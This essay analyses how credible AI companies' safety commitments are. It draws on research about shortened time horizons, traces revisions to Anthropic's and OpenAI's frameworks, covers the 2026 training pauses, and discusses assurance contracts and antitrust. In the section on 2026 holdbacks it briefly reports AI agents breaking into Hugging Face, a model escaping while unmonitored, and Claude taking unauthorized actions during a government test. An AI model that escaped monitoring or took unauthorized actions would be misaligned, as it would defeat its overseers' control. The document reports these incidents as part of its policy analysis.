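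When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Early in the period, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so more of the governors in their last term had already won re-election. Voters had removed some of the worst governors by then, and those who remained had experience in the job.

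Alt and colleagues separated the effect of a short horizon from the effect of choosing better people. Among first-term governors, those who could not run again spent about 5% more per head than those who could, and their states' yearly economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points lower. Among governors who could not run again, those in a second term spent about 4% less than those in a first. In this setting, choosing better people offset most of the harm from a short horizon.

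Similarly, Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, found that moving governors from two-year to four-year terms reduced state spending and revenue. Longer terms also mean fewer elections, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a longer time horizon.

None of these outcomes is a broken promise. Governors who spend more in their last term may be neglecting voters or doing what they always thought right. Corruption bears more directly on trust, and Alt and colleagues cite Ferraz and Finan, who found that Brazilian mayors eligible for re-election were less corrupt on average than those who were not. In the United States Congress, members about to retire have less reason to work hard, and they vote less often. But they also have less reason to pretend, and several researchers found that they vote more sincerely.

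The evidence on chief executives is more disputed. Dechow and Sloan reported in 1991 that companies spend less on research and development as their chief executives approach retirement. The common explanation is that departing executives cut long-term projects to raise the profits on which their last bonuses depend. Gibbons and Murphy expected to find the same pattern, but in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) they found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years.

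*R&D Investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* accepts that the cuts happen but doubts that opportunism explains them, since shareholders can see the research budget. It also cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that directors adjust executives' pay contracts near retirement to discourage the cuts. If so, these contracts may be acting as a commitment device that hides the effect of the short horizon in some companies.

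Retirement is a poor test of how executives respond to a short horizon, because a struggling company may both cut research and replace its chief executive. Fixed-term contracts give a more definite end date. The magazine strategy+business summarized a study in which investment fell by 8% in the second-last year of such contracts and by another 9% in the last. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) came closest to isolating the effect of a short horizon. It examined when chief executives became free to sell shares granted several years earlier, timing that current business prospects are unlikely to explain. Investment growth was lower when more shares were about to become saleable. This is good evidence that executives respond to short horizons, though it concerns investment rather than honesty.

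### Hurry

Time pressure needs separate evidence, because a person can be in a hurry and still have decades of reputation to protect. The best-known experiment is *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), in which Darley and Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway who was secretly working for the experimenters. One of the ten students who were told they were late offered help, compared with ten of the 22 who were on time and five of the eight who had minutes to spare.

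With groups this small, two or three students acting differently would change the results considerably. Batson and colleagues' 1978 follow-up also had only 40 students. Hurry again reduced helping, but mainly among students who believed that the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. They may have been torn between two obligations rather than indifferent to the man. An AI researcher who believes that the world depends on the next release could feel a similar conflict. Still, both experiments tested helping a stranger rather than keeping a promise, and neither led participants to expect a shorter future.

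### Applying the evidence to AI

The people in all these studies expected life to go on after the game or job ended. The students went home with their winnings, and the governors and chief executives still had reputations to protect after leaving office. Someone who expects a catastrophe may see no such future, so a short horizon could affect them more strongly.

Inexperienced players, however, respond less to the horizon. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the pooled experiments that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased opening cooperation by only about 13 percentage points in a player's first game, but by 61 points by the fifteenth. Students apparently had to play several games to the end before they fully responded to the horizon. AI developers will get no practice games, although people who already know the game theory might start out behaving like the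 experienced students.

Players in the laboratory also agreed about the rules. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found that participants predicted their partners' moves fairly accurately and expected different patterns in games with known and uncertain endings. AI developers don't share a forecast of how much time is left. Their situation resembles Dal Bó's games, in which a die roll decided whether play continued, more than games with a fixed number of rounds, except that each developer privately guesses the odds.

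None of these studies measured beliefs about AI. Researchers could ask staff at frontier developers when they expect decisive AI, then check whether they completed the safety tests they had promised and reported the results accurately. Investigators in the Indian state of Gujarat checked pollution auditors in a similar way, by repeating their measurements. But people with short horizons may choose to work at companies that move faster, so a link between forecasts and conduct would not prove that the forecasts caused the conduct. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to see a persuasive case for either a short or a long horizon, then giving them a chance to break a rule. For some participants, breaking the rule should benefit other people, because endgame reasoning appeals to people who want to save lives, and the players in these games could gain only money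 for themselves.

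## Company promises to pause or to meet safety conditions first

The most common commitment device among frontier developers is the safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a developer will apply at which level of capability or risk. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Outsiders can't immediately tell whether a developer has kept its word, but they can compare what they later learn with its framework. Several governments have begun to require such documents, although the companies still write and revise them.

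### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, promises to take a stated step, such as pausing, if a stated condition comes true. Anthropic's original approach to chemical and biological weapons is a typical example:

1. The developer sets a threshold, a capability that would make a model much more dangerous. Here it was the ability to help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make such a weapon.
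2. Staff test each new model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. If it has, the developer must have a stated set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included classifiers (programs that scan what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer accepts a stated consequence, in this case a pause in development and deployment.
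5. Somebody holds the power to amend the policy. At Anthropic, the board of directors approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

A promise built this way can be strict in its first four parts and still be weak, because whoever controls the fifth part can change the other four.

Testing has also proved harder than Anthropic expected. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such trials finish, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects time to be short. In this "zone of ambiguity",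 the developer decides for itself whether the condition holds. Anthropic says it took the cautious view in such cases and applied the safeguards anyway.

Companies have an incentive to break these promises, because a pause hurts them immediately, while any penalty for skipping one is late and uncertain. Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

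### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until the company knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic later described the policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

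The promise had an exception from the start. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to regulate. The exception now covered ordinary competition, but it was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the pause as binding.

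Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy's versions, which lists some of the company's lapses. In the first year, it completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Reporting these lapses counts in the company's favour, since outsiders would probably never have known about them. However, it responded to the late tests by extending the interval to six months.

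In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and a revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Two months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had expanded the policy by adding a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

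Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table lists the main changes that Williams and Freund identify.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | No such promise |
| Response to rivals | Strict safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals had no equivalent | Less strict safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead |
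| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model able to do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic owes at that threshold | A reasoned case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work toward the goals in its safety roadmap |

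Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. Every three to six months, it now publishes a risk report, a written argument about how much danger its models pose, with outside review in some circumstances. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself on. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, which Anthropic had done by April.

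Three more updates brought the policy to version 3.3 on 26 May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic would "remain free" to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it. Pausing was now optional, whereas Anthropic had once promised the public that it would pause under certain conditions. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

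### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says the old policy worked in some ways. It pushed the company to build better classifiers, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, and that mostly didn't happen. The test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

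Anthropic therefore expected the old rule to lead to a pause that no other company would join. It argued that less responsible developers would then take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have avoided the problem by defining the still undefined levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for that, because a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than an open retreat.

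But the argument about rivals depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. If they all drop their most demanding promises for this reason, the industry loses those promises, even from companies that would have kept them if the others had.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and then invoke its exception, or drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They think dropping it openly is best, because invoking the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. When they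 wrote, no other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

They still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and might have moved others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own roadmap goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

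The change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If informed observers had so little faith in the promise while it was in force, it can't have reassured rivals or regulators very much.

Critics have accused Anthropic of bad faith in two different ways. Some say it misled people before 2026 by letting its commitment look more binding than it was. Others say the commitment really was stronger than the company now suggests, and that Anthropic went back on its word in 2026. Williams and Freund accept part of the first accusation, since Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

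### Whether a published amendment is a breach

Anthropic arguably broke no promise. It had always called the policy a living document, it published the changes and its reasons, and it never skipped a pause that a model had triggered. Anyone who read the February announcement could tell exactly which promises the company no longer made.

But if a published amendment could never be a breach, a company could avoid any safety promise by amending it the day before it had to pause. So it matters whether the company had learned something new. Rachel, the runner with a $1,000 contract, has a good reason to stop if her knee gives out, but not if the run is just as unpleasant as she predicted. Anthropic had reasons of both kinds. It learned after 2023 that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped and that governments were slow to act. But it already knew about competition, as the exception in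 its original policy shows, and the promise was largely meant to help it resist competition.

It also matters who had relied on the promise. In defending Anthropic's strategy, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the employers they turned down. He doesn't name the promise to pause, but some recruits may well have had it in mind. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The recruits and companies received an explanation but had no say.

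Removing the threshold for automated AI research is the hardest part to defend, because Anthropic did so at about the time it was becoming unable to say with confidence that its models would stay below it. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a more distant one. Anthropic did not entirely abandon the subject, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and had already promised similar reports for more capable models.

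On balance, the amendment did not breach the policy, because the policy allowed amendments. But it withdrew a promise that people had good reason to rely on, and Anthropic was at fault for letting them think the promise was firmer than it was. The promise failed as a commitment device because Anthropic could remove it without any outsider's consent, and did so under the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand.

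A notice period would strengthen such a promise. A company could let amendments that tighten its policy take effect immediately but delay any that loosen it by six months, so that models finished in the meantime would still fall under the old rule. It could then correct a real mistake, but not avoid a pause that was about to take effect. Companies would probably resist a six-month delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would also hold up good corrections.

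### OpenAI's framework and its promise of computing power

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI therefore controls both the tests and the wording of the framework, much as Anthropic does with its own policy.

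The 2025 version also lets OpenAI respond to less careful rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its rivals, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. But OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met the conditions. The clause resembles Anthropic's old exception, except that OpenAI announced it in a blog post.

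Clear thresholds don't help much if the required safeguards are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praises the new structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it says the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair because a company that promises only to have a safeguard can keep its promise with an ineffective one.

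In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

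The departures and Leike's complaint are documented, but the reported size of the shortfall comes from unnamed sources. The promise gave no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power later. Nobody outside the company could check how much the team had used. If OpenAI had published each team's share every quarter, a shortfall would have become visible within months, before the people best placed to complain had left.

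These weaknesses are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and even a company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The study did not assess whether companies followed their frameworks, and it came before Anthropic's rewrite.

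### When companies held back in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide what could resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

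On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, as did many workloads involving Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

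OpenAI restricted work on Astra partly because of an earlier commitment. According to Fortune (2026), its framework had committed it to pausing a model's development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards. The restrictions are therefore the clearest case so far of an if-then commitment affecting what a company did. OpenAI acted when it thought the model might have crossed that threshold, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. Some training and testing continued because it already met the new security requirements.

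The other measures look more like decisions OpenAI made at the time than commitments it was keeping. OpenAI named no rule that required the two-week pause, which it used to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept the largest run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment, which the cybersecurity threshold doesn't measure.

The framework also did not prevent the July break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then commitment gives no protection if nobody notices that its condition has been met. OpenAI now requires much wider monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

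In August OpenAI also announced that it would change the framework, so both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules as their models approached or reached an important threshold, and neither needed anyone else's permission. OpenAI's announced changes mostly added safeguards, while Anthropic's February rewrite removed a promise.

Outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's account. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business press, in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, that some internet users suspected the pause was marketing, and others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had a different reason for pausing, but a company that chooses when and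 why it pauses will attract this suspicion.

Anthropic's first slowdown followed a similar course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. At the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, in one of which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

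Here too, the decision to pause seems to have been discretionary, as version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy allowed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned pretraining researchers (who normally work on the first and largest stage of training) to safeguards, and required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. But that last requirement amounted to a small if-then commitment within the company, although outsiders could not verify it.

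On 30 November, Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay, and that "we undertook it proactively". This decision was also discretionary, since Amodei cites a newly raised standard rather than a threshold that a model had crossed.

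The six-week postponement may do little to delay dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and estimated a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the postponed training run can start from better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

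Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing how much the delay reduces Anthropic's lead and Lifland how much it postpones dangerous AI. Neither effect measures how well the delay serves its stated purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. If the company uses the time well, the delay could reduce risk even if it barely postpones dangerous AI.

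Amodei also promised a smaller restriction. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of 14 days "very nearly makes me speechless". The restriction is precise enough that using a model too early would clearly violate it, but Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment" and so remains free to end it.

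It is unclear whether these steps hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's price proves little, but investors showed no sign of punishing the company for slowing down. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

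One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely finished a round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third didn't expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because until then Anthropic would lose trust and gain very little. This is speculation about Amodei's motives, but it fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this view, the announcement becomes less believable as superintelligence seems closer.

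A company that slows down at its own discretion can respond to dangers that no rule covers, as OpenAI did after July. But rivals can't plan around a decision they learn about afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the November delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic published the standard it means to meet and let an outside evaluator confirm the result before training began, the delay would become an if-then commitment that others could check.

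## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it expected to be the only company pausing. A company that pauses alone loses customers and its lead, while the danger from its rivals' models remains.

People who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about whether to stop unilaterally. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin discusses "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", a policy that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and warn the media and governments. Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to leave room for the more careful companies to build powerful AI first and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin replies that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate, because those people also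 think they are the good guys.

A company can make a conditional promise ("I will pause if you will") to avoid stopping alone. But if two companies each promise to pause once the other has, both can wait forever without breaking their word. An assurance contract avoids this by stating how many parties must sign and binding nobody until that many have. Crowdfunding websites often work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

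### Three companies and one contract

Suppose three frontier developers are each considering a year's pause for safety work. A company that pauses loses 3. Each pause also makes AI safer for everyone, which is worth 2 to each of the three companies. The numbers are invented. The table shows what one company gets, depending on what its rivals do.

| | Neither rival pauses | One rival pauses | Both rivals pause |
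|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Carry on | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A company's payoff is 1 higher if it carries on than if it pauses, whatever its rivals do. If the companies rely on promises alone, none of them pauses and each gets 0, although each would get 3 if they all paused.

Now suppose the three companies can sign an enforceable contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. If both of its rivals have signed, a company gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. If either rival has not signed, the company's signature has no effect. So no company can lose by signing.

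A company that expects a rival to refuse still has no reason to sign. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying a small bonus to everyone who signed if the contract attracted too few signatures, which makes signing the better choice whatever the others do.

If two signatures are enough for the deal to take effect, two companies can pause without the third and get 1 each, while the third gets 4. Each company would therefore like to be the one left out. Requiring all three signatures removes that temptation but lets any one company block the deal or demand special terms.

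### Where the contract breaks

A developer outside the contract can make it worthless. If a fourth company kept training and took enough business to raise the cost of pausing from 3 to 7, a joint pause would leave each of the other three with a payoff of −1, so none would sign. This is why developers in China come up in nearly every argument about an American slowdown.

Signatories may also cheat. A company that secretly continues while its rivals pause gets 4 instead of 3, so the expected penalty must be worth at least 1 to deter it. Suppose the penalty is 4, the chance of detection is one half and the penalty arrives after three years. With the discount rates used earlier, the expected penalty is worth about 1.25 to a developer that sees a 10% yearly risk of the end, and about 0.2 to one that sees a 50% risk, so the contract would deter only the first developer. Anyone who foresees this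 will hesitate to sign, because an honest company whose two rivals both cheat ends up with −1.

A contract among honest companies can also fail because one wrongly concludes that another has cheated. Suppose three companies each check both rivals every quarter, for a total of 24 checks a year. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that an honest rival has cheated, and a company that finds cheating may leave the contract. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm in a year is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, so there is a 71% chance that at least one company will have grounds to leave. Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each alarm would cut that to about 6%.

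A neutral judge would help too, since a company that wants to leave has a motive to find violations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both make some safeguards depend on what rivals do, but each company interprets the condition itself.

### Coordinated pacing and competition law

Amodei's September essay proposed something close to an assurance contract for the whole industry. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, partly so that outsiders could verify later promises about pace. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

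By "pacing," Amodei means that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He does not mean halting all training. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let developers take that time without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

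Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and the Trump White House pushed back.

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an injunction. The people potentially harmed are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

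According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

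Companies make conditional promises more credible by exchanging them in public. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it shows that the same exchange can serve as evidence of an illegal agreement.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because a broad exemption for a safety agreement could also protect a cartel.

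AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. An agreement to run the same biology tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly.

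A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything. In November Amodei proposed principles for such legislation, including a waiting period before developers use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic says it would wait if its rivals had to do the same. But the longer wait is easy to propose, because Congress may never require it.

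Coordination among democracies would still leave out some capable developers. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute, calls for a United Nations verification process that borrows from arms control, which has had to work between governments that distrust each other. It also proposes giving an international body authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would deal with the fourth company in the example, but negotiating it could easily take more time than people with short horizons think is left.

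### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an unusual conditional promise in its Charter, a statement of principles it published in April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stages of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

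Most promises weaken when time is short, but this one applies only then. It would also require the greatest sacrifice from OpenAI at that point, since the company would have to give up the race when the prize seemed closest.

The trigger leaves nearly everything to OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was value-aligned and careful about safety, that the rival's systems were about to count as AGI, and that the rival was ahead. Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. Anthropic would pass the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could say that it expected to get there first. The Charter doesn't name an outside judge or set a penalty.

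OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. By September 2026 there was a case for discussing it, because Karpf and others described Anthropic as winning the race. Instead, OpenAI launched several new products that month and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind were a form of cooperation, but it kept competing with both.

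This doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI could reasonably deny that any of the conditions holds. OpenAI could make the clause more useful by publishing a yearly judgment, with reasons, on whether any rival meets the conditions. Keeping the promise might also require legal advice, because an agreement between two leading companies to stop competing is the kind the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

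### The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The companies signed a common text, but no company's promises depended on how many others signed or complied.

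Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched each company's own publications and gave it one point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

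The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Membership may encourage good conduct, or large frontier developers may both publish more and be more likely to join.

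A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A company that said nothing about its excellent system for catching disloyal insiders would score zero on that indicator, even though describing a weaker system could earn the point. Some signatories do little model development, so it was odd to ask them to protect model weights.

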